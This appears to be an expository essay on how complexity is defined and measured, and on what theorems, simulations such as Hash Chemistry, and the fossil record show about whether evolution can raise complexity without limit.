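The crudest definition of complexity is whatever increases over evolutionary time. It is circular, because "evolution increases complexity" then means only that evolution increases whatever it increases. Vertebrate skulls, for example, have lost bones over time, and many parasites have lost body parts. Someone who held this definition would conclude that the number of bones or body parts has nothing to do with complexity, so no fossil could count against the claim that evolution increases complexity. The biologist Daniel McShea warned against the definition in 1997, and Edelman (2026), in *On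 the evolutionary dynamics of complexity and consciousness*, treats avoiding it as a basic requirement.

The definition is also useless as an objective. A search has to score each candidate when it appears, but this definition gives a score only after evolution has finished. The search could only keep whatever survives, which is natural selection without an objective.

A milder form of this circularity appears in practice. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, evolved simulated agents on a navigation task and used their fitness to judge candidate measures of complexity. If a measure did not rise as the agents adapted, they took that as a sign that it missed complex information processing. They concede that this biases the notion of complexity, because only useful traits can count as complex. But they think the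 bias does not harm measures based on information, since information that reduces uncertainty is always useful.

That may be right, but researchers who discard every measure that fails to rise with adaptation can't then cite the remaining ones as evidence that adaptation raises complexity. They can still use those measures as Edlund and colleagues propose, to estimate functional complexity where nobody has fitness data. Fitness can calibrate the measures only within one way of life, because an elephant's fitness can't be ranked against an ant's.

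### Measures fitted to a ranking

Most people would rank a human as more complex than a worm, and a worm as more complex than a bacterium. Someone designing a measure of complexity can test it against that ranking or keep adjusting it until it agrees. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, distinguishes two approaches. In one, researchers start from systems they already know to be highly capable and look for what these have in common. In the other, they fix the criteria in advance and then find out which systems are complex. McShea considers both worthwhile, but points out that if researchers choose the criteria with humans in mind, a trend with humans near the top is "virtually inevitable".

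*Informational laws of genome structures* (Bonnici and Manca, 2016) is a clear example of this adjustment. It compares seventy genomes, from microbes to primates, with random strings of the same length. Its first index, AC, measures how far a genome is from random, and Bonnici and Manca expected it to grow as organisms acquired more functions. But maize scored 3.67, while the primates scored less than 1.

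Bonnici and Manca called results like this biologically inconsistent and looked for a better formula. They divided AC by the logarithm of the genome's length to get a fraction x, which is 0.24 for maize, and considered x(1 − 2x). That expression is largest at x = 0.25, almost exactly where maize sits. They then moved to the more general form

x^γ (1 − 2x)^δ

and chose the exponents γ and δ so that the peak fell near the values of x found in most genomes with a high AC. With δ = 3, which they settled on, the peak is at x = 0.125 if γ is 1, and lower if γ is smaller. Having fitted the formula in this way, they suggested a law that genomes evolve by increasing the score.

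Some bacteria still outscored organisms that people usually consider more evolved. This time Bonnici and Manca kept the formula and reconsidered the bacteria instead, pointing out that a bacterium alive today has been evolving for as long as humans have. The point is fair, but maize has been evolving for just as long, and they had changed the measure because maize scored high.

Jiang and Xu (2010), in *The calculation of information and organismal complexity*, estimate the minimum genomic information needed to build an organism. Their estimate rises from thousands of bits for viruses to hundreds of millions for humans, and they recommend it because it correlates well with intuitive judgments of complexity. It may be a good estimate, but if we trust it because it agrees with our intuitive ranking of organisms, we can't also use it to confirm that ranking.

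Checking a measure against intuition can be legitimate. *self organization*, an online essay, in effect proposes calling a process self-organising if its statistical complexity rises over time. The argument for the definition is that it matches people's judgments in every case where they agree, and that experimenters can apply it to real data. This seems sound, because the measure could have failed on the agreed cases, and nobody used the disputed ones to design it.

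McShea's own criterion avoids circularity by not referring to evolution or humans. A system is more complex the more different types of parts or interactions it has, so an organism and a car are complex, while a raindrop and a rubber ball are simple. Under this criterion, humans may not be especially complex, and McShea notes that estimates at the time put the number of human genes in the same range as the lungfish's. The criterion also allows a fair test of whether complexity goes with intelligence, which requires measuring the two separately.

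McShea finds four independent kinds of complexity in this criterion, because one can count parts or interactions and, for either, count the types at a given scale or the levels of a hierarchy. There is no obvious way to combine the four into a single measure, just as there is none for combining volume and mass to decide whether a balloon is larger than a cannonball. Another difficulty is that someone has to decide what counts as a part. McShea advises relying on ordinary perception and studying structures where the division into parts is obvious.

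The larger problem is that a wrecked car counts as complex, just as a working one does. McShea accepts this because biologists often can't tell what has a function. They don't know, for example, whether it matters that the human heart is on the left. The compromise is reasonable for measuring fossils, but it would work very badly as a search objective, because a heap with enough different kinds of scrap would score higher than any machine.

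Biologists interested in function sometimes count parts as a proxy for it. According to *Parts as proxies* (2014), John Bonner used the number of cell types to represent the number of internal functions, reasoning that selection for efficiency should favour more division of labour. This is not circular, but it works only if parts and functions increase together, and they need not, since a scrapheap has many parts but little or no function.

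### What the thing does

A measure can instead refer to function directly. Functional information, which the biologist Jack Szostak and coworkers introduced, depends on how rare it is to be able to do a particular job. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, write it as

I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ),

where x is the function, Eₓ is how well a configuration performs it, and F(Eₓ) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform it at least as well. If one configuration in 2²⁰ (about a million) does the job, the functional information is 20 bits. For an enzyme, Eₓ might be how much it speeds up a particular reaction.

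If the function of a six-digit binary string is to contain many ones, 000000 has 0 bits of functional information, because all 64 strings have at least zero ones. A string with four ones has 1.5 bits, because 22 strings have at least four, and a string with five ones has 3.2 bits, because 7 strings have at least five. Only 111111 has six ones, so it has log₂ 64 = 6 bits, the maximum for this length. If the function is instead to contain many zeros, 111111 has 0 bits.

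With functional information, noise no longer wins automatically, because a random string usually performs any given function badly. But once the function is fixed, functional information adds nothing as an objective. Every configuration that does at least as well as a better performer also does better than a worse one, so the better performer can never have a lower score. If the function is the number of ones in a string, for example, ranking strings by functional information gives the same order as counting their ones. A search that maximises functional information is therefore an ordinary search for whatever function the designer picked, with the score expressed in bits.

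If the function is not fixed, random strings can again score as highly complex. If the function is "resemble 100110", the string 100110 gets the full 6 bits, and any other string of that length would get the same under a function made to fit it. Wong and colleagues argue that the dependence on context isn't subjective, because one can specify the function and the environment objectively. They are right about the calculation, since two people who agree on the function x will get the same number, but the formula doesn't help them agree on x.

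The calculation is also not currently feasible for most complex evolving systems, as Wong and colleagues say, because it requires knowing how well every possible configuration performs. An RNA molecule of 100 units has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, about 10⁶⁰. They nevertheless propose a law of nature that functional information increases under selection for function. This is partly true by definition, because selection keeps the better performers and better performance counts as more functional information. The law could still be false if selection stopped finding better performers.

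Unlike functional information, which depends on a specified function, physical complexity depends on an environment. In *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*, Adami and Cerf argue that a string on its own is neither complex nor random. Even a string of identical symbols could encode all of *Hamlet* if the decoding rules were elaborate enough. Adami and Cerf propose measuring how much information a string carries about the environment in which it has to function.

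They estimate this from a population of strings that have adapted to the same environment. Where a mutation does no harm, the symbol varies from one string to the next. Where a mutation is fatal, every survivor has the same symbol. The estimate is the length of the string minus the variability at each site:

C ≈ ℓ − Σ H(xᵢ|e),

where ℓ is the length and H(xᵢ|e) is the entropy at site i in environment e. If the strings have 100 binary sites and 40 of them vary freely, each of the 40 has an entropy of 1 bit, and the physical complexity is 100 − 40 = 60 bits. If nothing in the environment depends on the strings, all the sites drift and the result is 0.

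Adami and Cerf tried this on transfer RNA, a molecule that cells use to translate genes into proteins. They took 32 related sequences, each 76 units long, from the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. Some units form pairs that have to match, so one unit determines the other even when both vary between sequences. Counting both would subtract the same variability twice, so they counted each pair once. They also left out the three units that recognise the genetic code. The remaining 73 units had a total variability of about 29, which gives a complexity of about 44 units, or 88 bits.

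The method needs a population that has had time to vary. Fresh copies of one patternless string agree at every site and would score 100 bits out of 100, so Adami and Cerf ask for strings that have adapted independently. *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* points out that pooling several species lowers C, because sites where the species differ look random. It instead calculates C for each species and adds the results, on the grounds that the pooled result contradicts intuition. Even here, then, the ranking that people expect has some influence on the formula.

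A site adds to physical complexity only if changing it harms the organism. Raising physical complexity means making more of the genome matter for survival, which is close to adaptation but not identical to fitness. A short program that copies itself quickly can be fitter than a long one while having fewer sites that matter. Adami and Cerf expect physical complexity to rise, and never fall, while the environment stays fixed. This claim could turn out false, and Adami and others tested it in Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs. If the environment changes, sites that used to matter can start to drift, which lowers physical complexity.

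Neither measure is circular in a damaging way, because one can find out what a thing does, or what it needs to survive, before calculating anything. Both still pose a problem for the proposal to pursue complexity, which was supposed to spare the designer from choosing a task. Functional information requires the designer to choose x, and physical complexity requires the designer to choose the environment, which determines what is worth knowing about. If the function is simply to survive and reproduce, the search becomes natural selection again. Salthe, in *Natural Selection in Relation to Complexity*, says this choice of function is the source of the old charge that natural selection is a tautology, "the survival of those that best survive".

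Salthe also disputes that complexity increased in an Avida experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues. Their programs evolved to perform more logic functions, which the experimenters counted as a gain in complexity, while Salthe saw only more genes. Both sides agreed on what the programs did, and Salthe attributes the disagreement to definitions of complexity depending on the observer.

### An observer who can learn

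Some definitions accept this and make the observer explicit. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of artifacts, which could be designs, strategies or anything else, and who uses the ones so far to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

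- It is novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- It is learnable: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

E is the average over any randomness in the system. The first condition means that there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict, and the second means that seeing more of the past always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

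Television static fails the first condition, novelty, because once an observer learns that every pattern is equally likely, nothing becomes harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, learnability, because the old channels don't help to predict the next one. A series of aircraft designs might meet both conditions for a student of aerospace engineering. A mouse would find the designs new but could not learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace could understand them but might not find them new.

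Jürgen Schmidhuber's compression progress is an older idea of the same kind. A learner stores everything it has observed in as few bits as it can, counting the bits needed for its own model of the data. Something is interesting if it lets the learner shorten the total. Suppose a learner has stored 1,000 binary digits of pi uncompressed, in 1,000 bits, and then finds a 400-bit program that generates them. It has made 600 bits of progress, and the digits are no longer interesting. A record of coin flips yields no progress, however long the learner studies it.

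This is meant to solve the noisy-television problem, in which a program rewarded for failed predictions tends to get stuck watching static. Watching static brings no compression progress, so it would earn no reward. Herrmann and Schmidhuber add that the most interesting discoveries shorten the description of things the learner already knew. A learner that had stored a long table of planetary positions would make a lot of compression progress by learning the law of gravity.

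A learner knows its compression progress only after it has done the work, but a search has to decide in advance where to work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interest as *expected* future progress and study whether past progress predicts it. They prove, under certain assumptions about which strings are likely, that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time the learner has gone without one. Experiments with three very simple kinds of computer showed the same trend. A learner can reasonably use this result to decide when to give up on a subject, but not to recognise a promising subject it has never tried.

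Whether this is circular depends on how intelligent the observer has to be. Neither definition requires a human or a language model trained on human writing. If only such observers could tell what is interesting, the search for intelligence would begin with intelligence. Any learning procedure can be the observer, including a file compressor, though a weak observer misses things. Compressors that treat the digits of pi as random would overlook pi, much as the mouse overlooks the aircraft.

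The judge could also improve along with the search. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe a cycle in which a system learns from the material it has, uses what it learned to generate new material, and learns from that. The system does not need to start out intelligent, so the cycle is not viciously circular. It does need to keep learning, however, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber say that how to generate material that keeps it progressing is an open problem.

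### What fixing the observer achieves

The standard reply to the charge of circularity is that open-endedness can be measured once the observer is fixed. Hughes and colleagues require the error measure to be chosen in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could discard the system's output, make up a more interesting series, and declare the system open-ended. McShea asked biologists for the same discipline.

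Once the observer is fixed, a system can fail the test. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept acquiring new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period. They count AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, as open-ended for human observers because it kept finding strategies that could beat people who had studied its earlier ones.

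The rejoinder is that whether a system counts as open-ended then depends mostly on the choice of observer. Hughes and colleagues call that choice a "free parameter of great importance". They also grant that people could learn from AlphaGo's play largely because people invented the game.

A much simpler system shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a computer flips a coin at every step to move a marker one place left or right along an endless line, and each artifact is the marker's position. The best prediction of a later position is the latest known one, and the expected squared error equals the number of steps in between. An observer who has seen 10 positions expects a squared error of 2 for the 12th and 5 for the 15th, so later positions are always harder to predict. Once the observer has seen the 11th position, the expected squared error for the 12th drops to 1, so more history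 always improves the prediction. The marker therefore meets both conditions and counts as open-ended, even though its movement is entirely random.

If the observer predicts the moves instead of the positions, every future move is equally uncertain, so prediction never gets harder and the same system is not open-ended. The two observers have the same information, because anyone who knows the starting place can work out the positions from the moves and the moves from the positions. Both could have chosen squared error as their measure before seeing anything. Gershenson and Heylighen similarly argue in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* that the same system can appear to organise or disorganise itself, depending on the level at which the observer describes it.

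Compression progress handles the marker better. A learner can record either the positions or the moves at one bit per step, and once it has learned this, it can make no more progress. But the measure still depends on what the learner already knows and how long it computes. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) acknowledge this subjectivity in a companion position paper, *Interestingness is an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, and treat the objective measures, such as the length of the shortest program, as the limit towards which subjective learners strive. That limit is uncomputable, so any practical search has to use a particular learner, which somebody has to choose.

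## What can be proved about unlimited growth of complexity

Even if researchers agree on a measure of complexity, they still need to know whether a search can keep raising it. For some measures, mathematicians can prove the answer without running a simulation, and it depends largely on whether the process makes random choices.

### The logarithmic bound

A deterministic program, meaning one that makes no random choices, goes through the same states every time it runs. As with the coffee cup under fixed mixing rules, the program, its starting data and the number t are enough to reproduce the state at step t. The state's Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, therefore obeys

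K(state at t) ≤ K(program and starting data) + log₂ t + lower-order terms.

The lower-order terms cover the instruction to run the program for t steps, plus a few bits that mark where the number ends. After 10¹⁸ steps log₂ t is about 60, so a simulation with 100,000 bits of code and data cannot have reached much more than 100,060 bits. Doubling the run adds one bit, and adding 1,000 bits takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰¹. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) applies this to the universe. If the universe is deterministic and has made about 10¹²³ computational steps since the Big Bang, it has produced about 400 bits of information.

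The bound also applies to parts of a state, such as one organism in a simulated world, because adding the organism's address and length to a description of the state is enough to describe the organism. In a memory of 10¹² cells, the address takes 40 bits and the length takes at most 40 more.

The complexity is often lower than the bound allows. The number 10¹⁸ has a short description, so the state after exactly that many steps needs far fewer than 60 extra bits, although a typical number of that size needs nearly all 60. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, by Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, proves that if a deterministic system never repeats a state, the K of its state after t steps stays within a constant of the K of t. The state's complexity therefore rises and falls with the K of t, whatever the system is computing.

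This makes growth very slow but does not stop it. Only finitely many numbers have a K below any given level, so a program that just counts 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually pass every level. By the definition in the same work, counting is open-ended with respect to K.

The bound also places no limit on how long the short description can run. If running time is limited in the way Aaronson proposed for the coffee cup, the length of the shortest description can grow much faster. A biologist or file compressor analyzing an organism after 10¹⁸ steps works under such a limit.

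### Random mutation

A random mutation adds information that the program did not contain. If a mutation flips one digit in a genome of 1,000, recording which digit it flipped takes about 10 bits. Baumeler and Wolf (2016), in *Causality*, model physics as computation and likewise conclude that complexity grows at most logarithmically in a deterministic machine but can grow arbitrarily faster in a probabilistic one. A genome of 1,000 digits still cannot hold much more than 1,000 bits, so complexity can grow beyond that only if genomes get longer.

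The extra bits may be only noise. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* points out that the reasoning that shows randomly mixed coffee has tiny sophistication also applies to the output of any short program that makes random choices, however long that output is.

An evolutionary simulation with random mutations is a program of this kind, and so is the whole world if the laws of physics are short and involve chance. In that case, nothing on Earth would count as complex, which seems wrong. This suggests that sophistication, when it ignores computing time, misses what people find complex in living things.

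Most simulations use a pseudorandom generator instead of true randomness. It computes random-looking numbers by a fixed rule from a short starting number, the seed. With a 64-bit seed, the run is deterministic, and the logarithmic bound applies with 64 bits added. Few people would expect using a pseudorandom generator to stop evolution from working.

Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, imagines the same substitution for the history of the Earth, with pseudorandom choices replacing every accident. Living things would then have very little Kolmogorov complexity but about as much logical depth as they have now. Logical depth measures how long a near-shortest program takes to produce an object.

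Under Bennett's slow growth law for depth, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. For example, a flask of sterile nutrient solution turns into a bacterial culture quickly only if someone adds a bacterium, which already carries the results of a long history. A slow process can build up depth, but it is hard to prove that a particular one does. Bennett noted that nobody could exhibit a system that provably generates depth more than polynomial in the memory it uses. Such a proof would have to settle whether P equals PSPACE, meaning whether every problem solvable with polynomial memory is also solvable in polynomial time.

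### Complexity without ability, and the reverse

In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, used the bound to argue against the idea that a mind's power comes from its complexity. He was responding to an argument that an AI cannot improve itself without outside information, because a closed system cannot increase its Kolmogorov complexity.

Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth, makes them compete for a set number of generations, and prints the winner. The organisms would presumably become more and more intricate, but the winner's K would be no greater than the program's. Yudkowsky also says that the K of a closed system cannot increase at all, which leaves out the log₂ t term. The omission makes little difference here, because even a serial number for one organism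 in 10⁴⁴ takes only 146 bits.

The argument that Yudkowsky attacks has a theorem behind it. A program that can correctly tell, for every program of up to N bits, whether it ever stops must have a Kolmogorov complexity of roughly N bits or more. So solving the problem for longer programs requires more complexity, but adding complexity isn't enough to solve it, as Yudkowsky objects: "Swallowing a bucket of random bits will increase your Kolmogorov complexity too."

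Systems with a low K can also have great ability. Yudkowsky describes a 400-bit program that, given unlimited computing power, unfolds into a universe where civilisations arise and do mathematics for trillions of years. Everything they achieve has a total K of about 400 bits. A short program could also go through all possible proofs in order until it reached one of Fermat's Last Theorem. That proof would have a tiny K, even though mathematicians would find it very hard.

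I think this settles the matter for Kolmogorov complexity, but it doesn't apply to measures that depend on what a thing does, such as functional information. Because the 400-bit universe needs unlimited computing power, it shows only that a low K doesn't rule out intelligence, and it doesn't help anyone find intelligence with a real computer.

### Steady growth and undecidability

A program that counts is open-ended with respect to K, so Hernández-Orozco and colleagues proposed a stricter test, strong open-ended evolution, in which any drops in complexity must stay small compared with the complexity itself.

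They also define adaptation. If E is a description of the environment, a system is adapted at time t when a program of at most ε bits can work out E from the system's state:

K(E | state at t) ≤ ε.

Suppose an organism has to find food on a grid. It is adapted if a short program can compute the food's coordinates from the organism's genome. The environment may keep changing, so the organism may be adapted only at certain times, δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on.

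Their main theorem is that if a system keeps returning to adapted states, and those states show strong open-ended evolution, no algorithm can compute the list of adaptation times, even from a complete description of the system, its environment and its starting state. Any algorithm can identify only finitely many of these times.

The proof is by contradiction. If such an algorithm existed, the i-th adaptation time could be described by the algorithm, which has a fixed length, together with the number i. Almost every whole number is incompressible, so for almost every i all the regularity would be in the algorithm. Sophistication measures only regularity, so the sophistication of the time would stay close to the algorithm's length, apart from a term that grows like log log i. The complexity of a state follows that of its time, so the adapted states would keep falling back to very low complexity,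 which strong open-ended evolution does not allow.

This is why random objects have to score low on the measure. Under K, each incompressible i would score its full length, so the score would mostly keep rising. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove the theorem for sophistication, coarse sophistication, and a version of logical depth. They conjecture that it holds for every adequate measure but concede that a procedure of Bennett's for making deep strings seems to contradict this for ordinary logical depth.

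The theorem assumes a deterministic, computable system with infinitely many possible states, so strictly speaking it does not apply to simulations on real computers, which have finite memory. A deterministic program with finite memory must eventually repeat a state, and running it until then would be enough, in principle, to list every adaptation time.

It also does not explain how to get strong open-ended evolution, since unpredictability is only a necessary condition. Its only example adapts a model by Gregory Chaitin in which programs evolve to run for as long as possible before stopping. At each step, the system picks the longest-running program within a few mutations of the current one. This requires determining which programs ever stop, so no computer can run the example.

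### Random Boolean networks

*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (December 2025) looks for traces of the same effect in finite systems. A random Boolean network is a set of nodes that are each on or off. Each node's next state depends on the states of a few others, according to a randomly filled table. Biologists use such networks as rough models of genes that switch one another on and off. A network has a finite number of states (2¹⁰⁰ for 100 nodes), so if its rules are fixed, it must eventually enter a repeating cycle.

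The study scores a run of T steps by

Ω = (1/T²) Σ dⱼkⱼ,

where kⱼ is the length of the j-th cycle the network enters and dⱼ is the number of steps it spends there. A network that spends a million steps in one cycle of eight states scores 0.000008. One that visits ten cycles of 10,000 states, for 100,000 steps each, scores 0.01.

The experimenters ran 1,000 networks of 100 nodes for a million steps at each of 18 levels of connectivity. Ordinary networks scored close to zero throughout. Networks that occasionally switched between whole sets of rules did best when connections were sparse, and networks whose rules opened or closed responses according to context did best when connections were dense. The benefit of switching disappeared when the wiring was uneven and the nodes updated in random order. Random errors in reading the rule tables helped very little anywhere.

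The study presents the successful mechanisms as close relatives of undecidability. This seems a stretch, because one could in principle follow all 2¹⁰⁰ states of such a network, so nothing about it is undecidable. The experiment tested the effect of randomness and context.

Ω measures recurring novelty rather than complexity. Some very simple cellular automata scored well because they have long exact cycles, much as a clock with many positions scores well on statistical complexity. The dⱼ cannot add up to more than T, so Ω cannot exceed the length of the longest cycle divided by T. In any finite network, it must therefore approach zero as the run gets longer. The study presents Ω as a diagnostic for a limited time window and notes that it cannot show whether the recurring states are adaptive.

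### Room to grow: Hash Chemistry

Sayama (2018) argues in *Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution* that if the set of possible entities is finite, evolution will eventually find one that nothing can beat, and novelty will end. Sayama proposes letting entities form groups that evolution can copy as units. With 1,000 types of particle there are 500,500 possible pairs and 167,167,000 possible triples, and with no limit on group size the number of possible groups is infinite. Sayama calls this jump a "cardinality leap", after the mathematical term for the size of a set.

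Such a model needs a way to score groups of any size. Sayama used a hash function, which turns any data into an arbitrary-looking number but always gives the same number for the same data. In his model, Hash Chemistry, particles drift around a square. At each step the program picks random groups of neighbouring particles and hashes each group to get a fitness f between 0 and 1. It tends to copy groups with high f and delete groups with low f, and it occasionally changes a particle's type.

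In 50 runs of 2,000 steps, the population soon went through all 1,000 types of single particle, but the number of different groups that had copied themselves kept rising almost in a straight line. The groups also grew slowly. Sayama's best-fitting curve for the average number of particles copied together at step t is 0.318 ln t + 1.89, which gives 3.4 at step 100 and 4.3 at step 2,000. If that curve continued, the average would take about 10¹¹ steps to reach ten, but a curve with an upper limit fitted almost as well.

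Sayama then replaced the hash with fresh random numbers, so that no group had a consistent fitness. The population died out in all 100 runs. When the random numbers were biased towards survival, the population lasted and produced about three times as many new groups as the original model, but the average group size stopped growing. Selection was therefore needed for growth in group size but not for novelty.

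Sayama also had to limit how many particles could crowd together, to keep the computation manageable, and this limit made the set of possible groups finite after all. *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System* (2024) reports much stronger growth in a faster version without space.

*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, July 2026) reviews the whole family of models and extends the latest. This model runs on a grid, where each individual is a connected pattern of occupied cells. The program picks two occupied cells at random, scores the patterns they belong to with a hash function, and copies the higher-scoring pattern over the other, with some random deaths and mutations. Horiguchi and Sayama measured the size of the patterns and the number of different patterns that had replicated.

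In runs of 20,000 steps, ten times as long as before, patterns on grids of up to 300 cells a side stayed at an average of two or three cells, although new ones kept appearing. On grids of 320 or more, at least half the runs ended with patterns averaging thousands of cells, the largest with tens of thousands.

This runaway growth had little to do with the scores. Larger patterns contain more cells, so the program picks them for contests more often and therefore copies them more often. During runaway growth, average size and average score moved in opposite directions. The edge of the grid normally cuts off a growing pattern before it can take over. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges to remove the boundary, runaway growth occurred in 29 of 30 runs, including on the small grids. The dominant pattern then filled about 65% of the grid, regardless of the grid's size.

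A giant pattern that crowds out its rivals is not really what people hoped for from unlimited complexity, and Horiguchi and Sayama caution that size is only a simple proxy for complexity. The logarithmic bound also still holds. If the run uses a pseudorandom generator, even a pattern of 50,000 cells has a short description, consisting of the simulation's code, the seed, the step number and the pattern's position.

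### Zipf's law as a footprint

Corominas-Murtra, Seoane and Solé (2016), in *Zipf's law, unbounded complexity and open-ended evolution*, start from axioms instead of a model. They write the system's whole history up to time t as a string Σ(t) and require that

- K(Σ(t))/t, the average information per step, never falls;
- this average eventually exceeds every number;
- each step adds as little information to the history as the other conditions allow, which stands for heredity.

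Only a system that takes in more and more new information per step meets these conditions, such as one whose population keeps growing forever. For a deterministic program the average tends to zero, because the program and t determine the whole history. Random mutation at a steady rate also fails, because the average levels off.

For systems made of parts in various proportions, the same three demands become statements about entropy that lead to Zipf's law. In its best-known form, the law is that the second most common word in a long text appears about half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Suppose a system has four kinds of part in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, or 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. The least disruptive way to add a fifth kind is to shrink all the old shares by the same factor. Under Zipf's law, they become 43.8%, 21.9%, 14.6% and 10.9%, and the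 new kind gets 8.8%. If the shares fell off more steeply, entropy would level off as kinds were added, and if they fell off less steeply, each new kind would get a larger share than necessary.

Protein domains, the reusable building blocks of proteins, roughly follow Zipf's law, as do words and the modules of some evolved circuits. According to Corominas-Murtra and colleagues, open-ended evolution necessarily produces this pattern, but other mechanisms can produce it too, so finding it in a simulation would not show that the simulation is open-ended.

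The derivation also implies that as new kinds arrive, the share of the system made up of old kinds shrinks towards zero. By the time there are a million kinds, the original four make up 14% of the system, and in the long run its statistics carry no information about its early states. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues show that a system can avoid this if it stores its past in some other form, as a string does when new text is added at the end.

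### Growth and acting well

None of these theorems and models involves an agent that has to do well at a range of tasks. In Hash Chemistry, the scores are arbitrary by design. Changing one particle in a group gives an unrelated score, so a successful group got its high score by chance and has no ability that would help it elsewhere. If the hash function changed, evolution would have to start again.

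Hernández-Orozco and colleagues' definition of adaptation comes closest to describing competent behaviour, because an adapted state must contain information about its environment. But it requires only that some short program could extract that information, even if the organism never does. A stone with a map of the food carved on it would count as adapted. A program that prints every possible string in order would also count when it printed a description of the environment, so they require a system to stay adapted or to keep becoming adapted.

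A measure that rose only with performance on unfamiliar tasks would close the gap, but the designer would have to choose the tasks, as with functional information.

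## What the history of life shows

Proofs about programs don't show what natural selection does in practice. Life on Earth is the only long-running example, and biologists can check, at least roughly, whether life has become more complex and whether selection was the cause.

### Counting parts in animals

Most biologists since Lamarck have assumed that complexity increases in evolution. Their usual evidence is the sequence from single cells through invertebrates and fish to mammals and humans. McShea objects that this is a single case, and that an equal number of decreases might offset the many known increases. Only counts of increases and decreases across a fair sample of animals could settle the question, and few such counts existed when McShea reviewed them in 1996.

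The broadest count was of cell types. In 1993 James Valentine and colleagues plotted the number of cell types in living species that seemed to be primitive members of their groups against the date when each species' body plan first appeared. The highest number rose over time while the lowest stayed at one, so the average almost certainly rose too. But anatomists have studied vertebrates, especially humans, far more closely than other animals, so they have probably noticed subtler differences between vertebrate cells. The counts also come from living species, so they miss any group that used to be more complex. McShea thinks the data would fit an early burst of new cell types with little change since.

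Cisne counted the types of limb in aquatic arthropods. A lobster has claws, walking legs and swimming legs, while a trilobite's legs were nearly all alike. Both the average and the highest count rose over roughly the first half of the past 540 million years and then levelled off.

McShea measured how much the vertebrae in a single backbone differ from each other. They are nearly uniform in fish but vary a lot in mammals, so vertebrates as a whole have become more complex in this respect. McShea then compared ancestors with their descendants about 30 million years later in squirrels, ruminants, camels, whales and pangolins. According to Discover's *Onward and Upward?*, most comparisons showed no significant increase or decrease in complexity.

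Other cases are just as mixed. In ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, the folded seams of the shell grew more intricate for half the group's history, then became slightly simpler on average. Living in colonies became more common among sponges but less common among corals.

McShea warns that researchers may have picked groups in which they already expected a trend, and that a backbone may not represent the whole animal. He settles on "emphatic agnosticism" about whether there is an overall trend. Human brains are probably exceptionally complex, but so are the feathery tentacles of sabellid worms, by the standards of related worms. Nobody has a scale for comparing the two, so it is unclear whether the most intelligent species is also the most complex.

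### Drifting away from a wall

The maximum complexity of organisms can rise over time even if selection never favours complexity. John Maynard Smith pointed out in 1970 that there is a simplest possible organism. Life presumably began close to it, so complexity had much more room to increase than to decrease. In Gould's version of the argument, a drunkard staggers at random along a pavement with a wall on one side and a gutter on the other. He ends up in the gutter because the wall stops him from going the other way.

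Biologists call a rise of this kind a passive trend. In a driven trend, something makes increases more common than decreases, and the usual explanation is that selection favours complexity. The two can look alike at first. Suppose a thousand lineages start at complexity 0, and at each step each is equally likely to go up or down by one, except that a lineage at 0 stays there instead of going down. After 100 steps the average is about 7.5 and the highest is probably a little over 30, but about 80 lineages are at 0. After 10,000 steps the average is about 79, because the spread of a random walk grows with the square root of time. If 55% of the changes are increases instead, the average after 10,000 steps is about 1,000 and no lineage is near 0.

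Researchers can rerun a simulation with selection switched off, as Yaeger did in Polyworld, but palaeontologists have to infer the cause of a trend from its pattern. McShea's test uses the complexity of a group's simplest members. If this minimum complexity rises while the group is diversifying, the trend is probably driven.

A minimum that stays the same is much weaker evidence than one that rises. In the example with 55% increases, about 20 of the thousand lineages are still at 0 after 100 steps, so someone who looked then could easily mistake the driven trend for a passive one. Similarly, the survival of bacteria fits Gould's account, but it would also fit a weak or occasional push towards complexity. The test can also make a passive trend look driven, because the simplest members of a shrinking group may die out by chance.

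McShea's other test, comparing ancestors with descendants, avoids some of these problems but needs a good fossil record. The tests have given different results for different groups. The minimum complexity of arthropod limbs rose for a while, which suggests a driven trend. The trend in backbones looks passive, and the trend in cell types could be either.

*The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity*, an essay critical of Gould, grants the objection that evolution has no built-in drive towards progress but notes that it goes back to Darwin. Selection could still favour complexity for ordinary reasons, such as the division of labour Bonner described. Waddington suggested that a more diverse world offers organisms more complicated ways to live. In 1996, McShea found no solid empirical support for either idea.

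### Complexity without selection

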